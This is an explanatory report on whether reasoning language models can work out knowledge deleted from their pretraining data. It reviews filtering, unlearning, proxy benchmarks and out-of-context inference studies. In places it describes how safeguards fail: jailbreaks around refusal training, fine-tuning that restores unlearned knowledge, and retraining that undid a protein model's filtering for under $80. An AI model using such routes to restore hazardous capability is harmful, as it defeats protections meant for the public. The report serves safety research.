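# Can reasoning models work out what was filtered from their pretraining data?

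## What does pretraining data filtering remove, and how could reasoning restore it?

Pretraining data filtering is a safety measure for large language models. Before training, developers search the training text for material on a chosen subject, usually one that could help somebody build a weapon, and delete it so that the model never learns it. This assumes that a model cannot pass on what it never learned. That assumption is somewhat less safe now that developers also train models to reason at length before they answer, because a good reasoner can sometimes work out a fact it never read. A chemist who has forgotten a boiling point, for example, can often estimate it from the boiling points of similar compounds. Whether a language model can do the same with filtered knowledge depends on what the filter removes and what reasoning can add.

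### Pretraining and the filter

A language model uses millions or billions of numbers, called weights, to predict the text that follows a given passage. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of setting these weights. The model predicts each token, a unit about the size of a short word, in a huge collection of documents, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result is a base model, and everything developers do to it afterwards is called post-training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) argue that post-training mostly brings out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. If they are right, pretraining is the natural place to stop a model from acquiring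 hazardous knowledge.

Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, reports that the raw data for a recent model from the open-source Marin project contained 18.71 billion documents from 152 datasets. No staff could read that much, so software does the sorting. A safety filter adds one more pass to a process that already removes many documents for reasons unrelated to safety. Marin's pipeline, for example, dropped 2.33 billion documents as duplicates.

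Filtering usually follows the same steps. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers used a small language model to score every document for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They discarded the documents that scored above a threshold and pretrained a new model from scratch on the rest. For comparison, they trained a matching model on the same number of unfiltered examples. Developers choose the threshold, and a lower one removes more hazardous text but also more ordinary chemistry and biology.

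In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered billions of documents using less than 1% of the computation that training required. A word search kept every document that contained fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which was more than 90% of the collection, and only the rest went to a trained classifier. In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

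Filtering whole documents is imprecise, since an article about farming can contain one sentence about medicine. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. In one variant, they replaced the unwanted tokens with a blank marker. In another, they left the tokens in place so that the surrounding sentence still made sense, but didn't use them to update the weights.

All these methods delete text, which corresponds only loosely to knowledge. Rathi and Radford concede that their classifier recognises passages *about* a subject, whereas the real target is any passage that makes a model better at the subject, including some that never mention it. A filter aimed at one compound's boiling point leaves the rest of organic chemistry in the data, as it must if the model is to remain useful for chemistry.

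The word "filtering" also covers very different practices. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists pretraining filtering and safety post-training as separate parts of its safety work, but the filtering removed only duplicates, sexual content and personal data. Detection tailored to individual harms was left for the future. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the effect. Readers can therefore infer little about which facts a model lacks from a company's bare statement that it filtered the data.

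### Refusal training and unlearning

Two other safeguards have the same aim but work on a model that has already learned the material. One is refusal training, in which developers train the model to decline dangerous requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, and a user may still get at it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the refusal. This weakness makes filtering attractive. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the O'Brien paper, argues that even a fully jailbroken model is of little help if it has no dangerous knowledge.

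Unlearning goes further than refusal by changing a trained model so that it no longer shows some piece of knowledge. The method Rathi and Radford used for comparison retrains the model until text on the forbidden subject produces random internal activity, while text on other subjects still produces the usual activity. Such methods can look thorough in a test. But according to Rathi and Radford's summary of the literature, a few steps of fine-tuning, which is further training on a modest amount of new text, are often enough to bring the knowledge back, which suggests that the model still had it.

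The difference between unlearning and filtering matters when a model produces a supposedly absent fact after a long stretch of reasoning. If the developers used unlearning, the fact may have still been in the weights, and the model may have recalled it while reasoning. If they instead filtered the data perfectly, the model has nothing to recall and must have reached the correct answer some other way.

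Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because developers cannot monitor their use and anyone who downloads them can remove their refusals. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls stringent filtering one of the most promising safeguards for these models and says developers have sometimes cited it to justify releasing weights.

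### Proxy benchmarks and chance level

To find out whether a filter worked, researchers have to ask the model questions about the missing subject. Publishing questions and answers about weapons would be dangerous, so they use a proxy benchmark, which tests harmless knowledge that tends to accompany hazardous knowledge. The most common one in this field is WMDP-Bio, which has about 1,200 multiple-choice biology questions written by subject experts. Rathi and Radford chose a more distant proxy, ordinary medicine, because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability.

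Each WMDP-Bio question has four options, so blind guessing gives 25%. Scores only carry information by their distance from that floor. Chen and colleagues accordingly computed a relative score:

(accuracy with filtering − 25) ÷ (accuracy without filtering − 25)

The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of WMDP questions correctly, and the filtered model answered 30.8%. Guessing would score about 25%, so filtering reduced the score above chance from 8.7 points to 5.8, which was reported as a 33% reduction. That sounds much larger than a drop of 2.9 percentage points because the unfiltered model was not far above chance to begin with.

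A model can score above the 25% chance level on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they made two harder versions of the test. For one, they removed every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the other, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing the options together. These precautions matter more for a reasoning model, which can compare the four options and eliminate implausible ones before it answers. Its above-chance score may then reflect test-taking skill rather than recovery of the missing fact.

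### What a reasoning model adds

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and then defended that answer. A reasoning model tried a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle, compared each with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean.

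Developers produce this behaviour mostly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, an automatic verifier checks the final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes its procedure. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program compared mathematical answers with the known solution and ran code against test cases. Each attempt then received an advantage, equal to its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm uses these advantages to adjust the model's weights in favour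 of the right attempts.

Nobody showed DeepSeek-R1-Zero how to reason, but its answers grew longer during training, with more checking and more changes of approach. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The longer answers require extra computation for every question. Developers use the term "inference-time reasoning" for computation that a model does on a problem after training, mostly by writing a longer chain of thought.

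Some indirect evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly does not give a model new facts. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built hybrids in which a base model wrote the text and a signal from its reasoning counterpart determined when it was steered towards a step such as checking or backtracking. When the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% of its advantage over the base model on mathematics tests. When it had been trained by distillation, that is, on the written output of a stronger "teacher" model, they recovered about 11%. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it could already perform, while distillation adds something new. The experiment concerned habits of reasoning and did not test factual knowledge,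 but it is consistent with the idea that a filtered model finishes reinforcement learning with much the same facts and a better ability to combine them.

### Four routes to a missing fact

1-Heptanol, a harmless alcohol with seven carbon atoms in a chain, boils at about 176 °C. Suppose a developer deletes its data sheet and every other page the filter can find that gives the boiling point, then trains a model from scratch. A user asks for the boiling point, and the model answers "176 °C". This could happen in at least four ways.

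**Missed documents.** If a German supplier's catalogue lists the compound under its German name and the blocklist has only the English one, the page stays in the training data and the model can memorise the number from it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes getting good labels at this scale as a critical challenge for filtering, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the internet's many languages among the difficulties. A model may need very little text to learn from. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that could produce some basic French even though its English training documents contained only occasional scraps of it. They also warn that larger models might pick up a dangerous ability from the few samples that a filter misses.

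Filtered information can be supplied in the prompt, either by a user who pastes in a data sheet or by a model that looks it up with a search tool. When researchers do this on purpose, they call it an open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested their models with and without the abstract that held the answer. With the abstract, the filtered models came close to the unfiltered one. Reading a number off a page differs from working it out, but the two can be hard to separate when a model searches the web halfway through its chain of thought.

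**Retraining** can restore a filtered fact, such as the boiling point of 1-heptanol, if somebody fine-tunes the model on a handbook of solvents. This can be cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) undid the filtering of their largest protein model, which handles protein sequences instead of prose, for about 80 US dollars of computing time (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). A developer who distils from an unfiltered teacher may also restore the boiling point by accident if it appears in the teacher's text. Reinforcement learning could do the same if the question set happens to include 1-heptanol and the verifier rewards only the answer 176.

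**Derivation.** A model can estimate the boiling point of 1-heptanol, which has seven carbon atoms, even if no training document stated it. If the model has learned that 1-hexanol, with six carbons, boils at about 157 °C and 1-octanol, with eight, at about 195 °C, it can infer that 1-heptanol boils about halfway between them, at 176 °C.

A model can infer a filtered fact during training, before anyone asks about it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned models only on the distances between an unnamed "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. When later asked what the city was, a model could answer Paris without a chain of thought and without the distances in its prompt. The researchers presented this as a first step towards finding out whether a model could piece together a censored fact from scattered hints. They found the ability unreliable, particularly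 in smaller models with more complicated patterns to learn. A chain of thought gives a model a second chance to combine the hints, explicitly, when it answers the question.

Only derivation bears on whether reasoning can defeat a filter. Better classifiers would catch the German catalogue, and a developer who keeps the weights private and controls the model's tools can limit retraining and search. Even after a perfect filter, though, a model could still estimate heptanol's boiling point from those of hexanol and octanol. Because the user sees the same "176 °C" in every case, leakage (the survival of supposedly removed information in the training data, the prompt or another model's output) can be mistaken for derivation. The chain of thought does not settle which one occurred, since a model that had memorised the figure from a stray catalogue could still write out an interpolation that ends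 there.

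## Which missing facts can be inferred from what a model still knows?

How much a filtered model can recover depends on the links between the facts it lost and the facts it kept. The boiling point of 1-heptanol is easy to derive because the filter left in those of 1-hexanol and 1-octanol, and boiling points rise steadily along the series. Many other facts can't be inferred this way. For example, a model that never read when a novel came out can't work out the year from what it knows about novels in general.

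### Facts that follow by logic

Missing facts are most tightly linked to known ones when they follow by deduction. Let K be the set of facts that remain after filtering, and R a set of rules that produce new facts from old ones. The deductive closure of K under R, written Ω(K, R), is K together with every fact that can be derived from it by applying the rules repeatedly. A removed fact k is recoverable by logic if it lies in Ω(K, R).

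*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented family. The fact to remove is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. A model that loses this fact may still know that Camila's husband and Wyatt's father are both Xavier Ross. One rule in R is that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. The deleted fact can be deduced by applying this rule with Camila as X, Wyatt as Y and Xavier as Z.

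To prevent this, a developer has to delete one of the two premises as well. Even that may not be enough, because other facts may imply the premise. If the model loses "Camila's husband is Xavier" but keeps "Xavier's wife is Camila", it can recover the premise from the rule that if B is A's wife, A is B's husband. It can then use the premise to recover the deleted fact about the child.

Wu and colleagues use "deep unlearning" to mean deleting enough facts that a target fact k can no longer be deduced from those that remain. There are usually several ways to do this, and a set of deletions is *minimal* if every deletion in it is necessary. For more than half of the facts in their dataset, they found between 6 and 17 minimal sets. Removing a single fact this way could require deleting more than ten facts.

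They then tested whether existing unlearning methods can prevent a target fact from being deduced. They fine-tuned four language models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules connecting the relationships. They applied four unlearning methods to 55 target facts, one at a time, and computed two scores. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the method the best score. Accuracy is the share of the other facts that the model kept. If recall is below 1, the target can still be deduced.

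No method averaged at least 0.8 on both scores with any of the four models. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the target fact, had an average recall of 0.75 on Llama2-7b when it kept accuracy at 0.8 or more. So for at least some of the 55 targets, someone could still have deduced the deleted fact from the remaining facts and the rules. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact itself with little loss of accuracy, so a test of that fact alone would not have shown that it could still be deduced.

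These unlearning experiments measured which facts could be deduced, not whether a model would deduce them. The same logic applies to filtering if K is what the model learned from the text left after filtering. If a filter removes only the sentences stating k, k can still be deduced whenever its premises remain elsewhere, but removing whole documents on a subject will often remove some of the premises too.

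The family example is also simpler than most science. In a real family, Camila might be Wyatt's stepmother, and the rule would then give a false answer from two true premises.

### Combining facts from memory

An ideal reasoner could derive everything in the closure, but language models often don't, even when an inference needs only two facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models invented facts in separate training examples, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models had learned the individual facts perfectly but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. They usually answered correctly when they could write out the intermediate step.

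The models could, however, combine two facts without a chain of thought if both had appeared in the same training document or if one came from ordinary pretraining. For example, after learning that Python is the favourite programming language of Kevin, an invented person, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in newer models and with real facts. A typical question was the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, which takes two facts to answer. With reasoning switched off, three large open models correctly answered 37–64% of two-fact questions from memory, and at most 12% of questions that took four facts or more. The researchers had checked that each model knew every fact involved. When they put the facts in the prompt instead, under invented names, the models correctly answered at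 least 94% of questions that took up to three facts.

This gap helps explain what a chain of thought does. Once a model has written "the director of *Jaws* is Steven Spielberg", that fact is in its context, and answering the rest of the question takes only one more step. A reasoning model should therefore recover more of the closure than a model that answers immediately, although the closure stays the same size.

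### What longer thinking cannot add

Suppose a chemist wants the best conditions for making an ester. There are four possible solvents, four catalysts, eight temperatures and eight reaction times, which makes 1,024 combinations. A filter has removed every page that gives the answer from the model's pretraining data, and the model initially has no reason to prefer any combination.

Information theory measures this kind of ignorance in bits. Each bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities, and 1,024 is 2¹⁰, so the model lacks 10 bits. Suppose general chemistry rules out three of the catalysts and six of the temperatures. That leaves 4 × 1 × 2 × 8 = 64 combinations, or 2⁶. General chemistry has therefore supplied four of the 10 bits, and the model still lacks six.

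If nothing else the model knows favours one of the 64 combinations, more reasoning won't narrow them down. A guess would be right about 1.6% of the time. The six missing bits of information have to come from outside the model, such as from a document that gives the answer or from experiments. Six experiments would be enough if each could rule out half of the remaining combinations, but testing the combinations one at a time would take about 32 experiments on average.

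This is an instance of a general theorem, the data processing inequality. Let T be the right answer, D everything the model has read, including the prompt, and A the answer the model works out from D. Then

I(T; A) ≤ I(T; D)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Computation can bring the left side closer to the right side, but it can't push it past.

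Narrowing the possibilities can still be very useful. In mathematics, reasoning alone may recover the missing fact, because a theorem follows from its axioms and no observation is missing. In the ester example, reasoning longer about solvents might lead the model to assign a 50% probability to one of the 64 combinations and spread the rest evenly over the other 63. Its uncertainty would then fall from 6 bits to about 4, and its best guess would be right half the time. But that improvement would depend on facts about solvents that the model already had, and the model would have no way to check whether a particular guess was right.

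### Hints scattered over many documents

Like general theory, weak hints in safe documents can shorten a list of candidates. There may be thousands of them, none of which gives the answer alone. Working out a hidden fact from many such observations is called inductive inference.

The "City 50337" experiment in *Connecting the Dots* shows how a missing fact can be inferred from other facts. Each distance places the unknown city on a circle around a known one. Two circles cross at no more than two points, and a third circle normally determines which point is right. The distances together therefore determine the location, although no single sentence reveals it.

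The researchers replaced the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with random numbers and added noise to the distances so that the models couldn't match them to figures they had memorised. They then fine-tuned ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city. When asked to name a hidden city, the models were right 56% of the time on average.

Results on the other tasks were uneven. In one, the models were trained only on individual coin flips. Their absolute accuracy was low, but the probabilities they gave for a coin's bias distinguished 70% heads from 80% heads in 22 of 24 cases, which takes at least 122 flips to do with 90% confidence. In another, the models were trained only on the inputs and outputs of unknown functions. They could usually write down a simple function such as *x* + 14 but struggled with more complex formulas. They did poorly,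 though still better than the baseline, when each training example came from one of two unnamed functions. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them.

The researchers thought that models of the time were unlikely to manage this in real cases that mattered for safety, which would need much more complex inferences. They also trained their models only on hints, whereas in pretraining the relevant sentences would be among billions of irrelevant ones. The variety of pretraining text might help, though.

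Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) reported a much more negative result in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*. They taught a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model the birth year of one invented person and the fact that a second person was born in the same year, then asked for the second person's birth year. The model scored 5.0%, which is what guessing among the 20 possible years would give. It scored 6.0% when the two facts appeared next to each other in training, and 100% when both were in the prompt.

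Hu and colleagues also trained the model to write out the facts it needed before answering. This raised accuracy to 93.5% when the question was whether two people shared a birth year, compared with 50% for guessing. But the model still scored only 7.5% on the original question, because it never correctly recalled who was born in the same year as whom, and a chain of thought can only combine facts that the model retrieves.

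Model size may explain some of the difference between the two studies, since Hu and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters. The training data probably matter too. A model that has inferred that City 50337 is Paris can better predict every distance in its training set, so training reinforces the inference. In the birth-year experiment, linking the two people made nothing in the training text easier to predict. If that is the reason, a removed fact is most likely to be inferred when knowing it would make many of the retained documents easier to predict.

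Later work has not shown the ability to be much more dependable. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested abduction, or inferring the most likely explanation for some observations. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that always replies in German. Then they showed it sample replies as if it had written them and asked for its name. GPT-4o could identify itself as Pangolin from the German replies. It mostly failed with the other two chatbots, one that gave wrong yes-or-no answers and one that chose words beginning with vowels. In the vowel case, seeing the replies made GPT-4o less likely to give the right name.

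An inference may also look successful but be false. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained five open models on facts about invented people. In one version, people who lived in a given city spoke the local language. In others, the researchers made up the connection, such as one between a person's sport and their taste in music. The models learned both kinds of pattern from a few examples and applied them to new people.

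The models learned the real pattern more easily, almost always ranking the expected language first. But they also learned the made-up patterns. The models ranked ten candidate answers from 0 (top) to 9, and the answer that fit the made-up pattern had an average rank below 2 in 17 of 20 combinations of model and pattern. A filtered model could likewise extend an accidental regularity in its remaining data and produce a wrong value for the missing fact.

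### The frontier of possible truths

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, offer a theory of how often such guesses are right. They start from Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts. A model has to read arbitrary facts somewhere, such as the year *The Shining* came out, while systematic facts, such as 2.345754 being less than 8.754, follow from rules. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that scientific discoveries fit neither category well, because they often start as plausible guesses.

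They therefore divide the statements a model has never seen into two groups. The "frontier of possible truths" contains statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle, each with a probability of being true between α and β. The second group contains the many other statements, nearly all of which are false. When a model produces statements from the frontier, the expected ratio of true statements to false ones lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If each statement has an even chance of being true, the model produces on average one false statement for each true one. The 64 ester recipes would be a frontier on which α and β are both 1/64, so the model would produce on average 63 wrong recipes for each right one.

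The theory also limits how much a model can discover, based on the monofact rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. A birdwatcher who has seen most species only once should expect to meet many new ones. Similarly, many one-off facts suggest that plenty of truths remain outside the training data. Apart from the terms for calibration error and sample size, the expected probability that the model produces a true frontier statement is at most β times the monofact rate. If β is 0.5 and the monofact rate is 30%, the limit is 15%.

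Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the theory on two tasks. In the first, a model received a list of chemical elements, some desired properties and a crystal structure with the composition hidden, and had to name the exact material. The materials in the training set came from a November 2024 copy of a public database, and those in the test set first appeared in the September 2025 copy. In the second task, the model had to choose the one edit to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would produce a given level of gene-regulating activity in three cell types. The researchers varied the monofact rate from 0 to 100% while keeping the number of examples fixed.

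Both models tested made more discoveries in both tasks as the monofact rate rose. With 16 attempts per question, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the new materials when no chemical system appeared only once in training, and 27.8% when all of them did. A material counted as found if any of the 16 attempts was right, so a user who didn't have the answer would have up to 16 formulas to test.

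The researchers also ran the materials task at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More reasoning led to more discoveries, as one would expect if short answers leave some implications of the data unused. At every level of effort, though, models whose training data had a higher monofact rate still made more discoveries.

The model's success rate depended heavily on the information in the prompt. It fell from 27.8% to 13.9% when the prompt contained only the list of elements. It rose to 56.4% when the prompt included half of an explanation written by Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model that had seen the answer, and to 97.3% with the whole explanation.

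Knowledge from another field was a poor substitute. Models fine-tuned only on the DNA task did far worse on materials, however many monofacts their DNA data contained. This is mildly encouraging for filtering, because it suggests that a model needs data from a field to guess well in it. But the evidence is indirect, because only the fine-tuning data varied, and both models had already been pretrained on ordinary data that nobody had filtered for chemistry.

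### Independent of the documents, competent at the task

Even proof that the removed documents had no influence on a model would not establish that the model is ignorant of their subject matter. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They imagine drawing a set of safe documents and a set of harmful ones independently of each other, removing all the harmful ones and training on the rest. The mutual information between the finished weights and the harmful set is then exactly zero, but this concerns only the particular documents in that set. The model may still be good at the harmful task, because safe data can support it too.

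Suppose a developer removes 500 randomly chosen multiplication problems from the training text and leaves 50,000 others in. A model that has learned to multiply will still solve the missing problems, even though nobody could tell from its weights which ones were removed.

Studies of grammar show the same effect in real language models. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes models trained from scratch on text filtered to remove a particular construction, such as a subject followed by a prepositional phrase ("the keys on the table"). The models could still judge which sentences were grammatical almost as well, so they had evidently learned the missing construction from related ones.

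Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for sentences that help a model learn a grammatical pattern without containing it. For each of 15 patterns, they estimated how much each of about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences had contributed to a small model's grasp of the pattern. From the sentences that didn't contain the pattern, they removed the 60,000 most influential, about 2.5% of the text, and trained the model again. For all 15 patterns, accuracy fell further than when they removed a comparable random group, by a median of about 12 percentage points.

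For the five patterns common enough to allow the comparison, removing these indirect examples did more harm than removing 60,000 direct ones. The comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers chose the indirect examples for their influence and the direct ones at random. Still, a filter that removed only sentences containing the pattern would have left much of the useful evidence in the data.

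Grammar is unusually easy to learn this way because it is regular and every sentence offers some evidence about it. By contrast, a model won't know the year a novel came out if no document in its training data gives the year or hints at it. Practical procedures usually combine general technique, which ordinary textbooks teach, with particular settings that somebody found by trial and error. A filter can remove the settings much more easily than the technique.

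## How ignorant are filtered models before they reason at length?

Filtered models know less about the removed subject than matching unfiltered models, but how much less depends on the test. The same filtered model can look completely ignorant on one version of a test and half-informed on a multiple-choice version. This matters because we can credit a long chain of thought only with what the model couldn't already do without one.

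### Choosing an answer from a list

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from general web text, and the last 50 billion included more science. Their "strong" filter removed every document that the word search flagged. Their "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but in the last 50 billion it kept flagged documents that the classifier rated harmless. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models did not get less training.

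| Training data | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, fill-in | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

The multiple-choice column leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The fill-in column comes from the version that never shows the options together. Guessing scores about 25% in both.

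The strongly filtered model did no better than guessing on the fill-in version, but on multiple choice it kept 10.4 of the unfiltered model's 18.0 points above chance, or 58%. The options evidently help. Suppose a question asks for the boiling point of 1-heptanol and offers 176 °C, −40 °C, 900 °C and 3,000 °C. A model that knows only that heptanol is a liquid alcohol can pick the right answer without having learned the number. It can also use cues unrelated to chemistry, such as the length of an answer.

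A failed experiment suggests that such cues matter. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology documents to the training data to make the filtered models even less capable, but the documents often raised the models' scores. False documents were unlikely to have taught the right answers, so the researchers suspected that text resembling biology writing had made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

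The fill-in version, by contrast, probably understates what a model knows, because a model may know a fact but expect different wording. The unfiltered model also scored lower on this version. The filtered models' real knowledge may therefore lie between the two columns. It is unlikely to be exactly zero, because the filter was not perfect. On labelled test documents, the word search caught about 98% of those on the unwanted subjects, and roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

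Chen and colleagues tested their filter only on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where it reduced the score above chance by 33%. By the same formula, the strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues reduced it by 42% on multiple choice and by 100% on the fill-in version. The 33% is also uncertain, because each of the two scores used to calculate it has a margin of ±0.4 points. If those margins are standard errors, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 44%.

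Guessing cues could make a filter look weaker than it is, because no filter can remove them. If 3 of the 8.7 points that Anthropic's unfiltered model scored above chance came from such cues, then filtering cut the points that came from actual knowledge by about half, from 5.7 to 2.8. But neither of Anthropic's models can have used the cues very thoroughly, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions.

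The same experiment shows that a classifier can do well on test documents and still filter poorly. The classifier that did best on synthetic test documents was a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. When Chen and colleagues combined it with their smaller classifier to filter real pretraining data, the resulting model did slightly *better* on the hazardous questions than the unfiltered one. They suspected that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

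### Supplying the missing fact

In O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one when given the abstract containing the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it.

This test required models to read, but not to derive anything. It still bears on reasoning, because a fact that a model derives in its chain of thought ends up in its context, just as the abstract did. Filtering makes the fact harder to derive but apparently does little to stop the model from using it afterwards. For example, a model that correctly estimates the boiling point of heptanol can then use it to answer other questions.

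O'Brien and colleagues found that a second safeguard, circuit breaking, could close part of this gap. It trains a finished model so that text on a chosen subject disrupts the model's internal activity. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract gave the answer, but this protection failed when the researchers also fine-tuned the models on the subject. The researchers add that search tools may make less difference than the test implies, because someone who can find the right abstract can usually read it without a model's help.

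### What a 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford removed medical text from training data while trying to preserve biology. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted medical articles. For each filtered model, they estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict those articles equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with individual medical tokens removed had used about 7,000 times as much computation as an unfiltered model would need. Removing whole documents instead gave a ratio of only about 30.

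If the filtered model took 7,000 hours to train, an unfiltered model on the same hardware would know as much medicine after about one hour of training. This compares only training computation, so it doesn't mean that a filtered model would have to think 7,000 times as long to answer a medical question. It might work out some missing facts in a few lines of reasoning, but it could not work out others however long it reasoned.

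The figure can also mislead because an unfiltered model stopped after one hour of training is bad at everything, whereas the filtered model is bad at medicine but otherwise about as good as a fully trained unfiltered model, and it can reason from the rest of its knowledge. On multiple-choice tests, filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or on non-scientific subjects.

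Rathi and Radford also found severe ignorance in their other tests. After further training on multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, one based on Indian medical entrance questions and the other on the American licensing exam. The researchers also trained versions to chat and asked them common health questions from search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the token-filtered models' answers to be about 10 times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and up to 20 times less according to a caption in the paper. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

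These results depended on accurate labels. When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a worse classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the model then also loses some of its permitted knowledge.

### How much a model learns from everything else

Other experiments show how much of a subject a model can pick up without reading about it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small module of extra neurons to each layer of the network for every restricted subject. When the model trains on virology text, for instance, it predicts using both its general weights and the virology module. Training always updates the module but updates the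 general weights only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge should therefore collect in the module, which a developer can delete before release.

GRAM is meant to save money. With ordinary filtering, a company that wants one model with virology knowledge and one without has to train each separately. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that a single GRAM run with four modules can produce 16 combinations of knowledge. Anthropic had not used GRAM in any of its production models and was not sure it ever would.

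Roland and colleagues measure knowledge with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.65 on a subject means that the model predicts text on it as well as the unfiltered model did 65% of the way through training. In a small experiment with 2 million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics, a filtered model trained without any stories from the category "A Deadline or Time Limit" had a ratio of 0.65 on that category. GRAM with the module deleted had a ratio of 0.61. So most of what a model needs to predict these stories can be learned from stories about other things.

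Specialised science presumably transfers less than children's stories do. The researchers also trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module removed a subject about as well as filtering did. Deletion also limited relearning about as well as filtering when the researchers fine-tuned the model on roughly half a million tokens of the missing subject, whereas an unlearning method mostly failed to.

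GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. The filtered models learned from the unlabelled restricted text, and their average ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85. The GRAM models' average was 0.60, apparently because their modules took in similar text even when it was unlabelled.

However, GRAM is a less clean test than filtering of whether a model can derive missing facts. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, restricted text could update the general weights about half the time. If such a model later produced a supposedly missing fact after a long chain of thought, the fact might already have been in those weights.

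### Putting the data back

Retraining is a particular concern for specialised biological models, which developers often release openly. Wei, Siegel and Henderson note in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that developers of these models rely on filtering to prevent misuse.

Maiwald and colleagues tested this with protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, that learn to fill in hidden parts of a protein sequence. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. Retraining on the removed data restored the lost performance. The largest model caught up between two checks, the first after $47 of computing time and the second after $79. The next largest, with 650 million parameters, would cost about $15 to retrain at the same rates.

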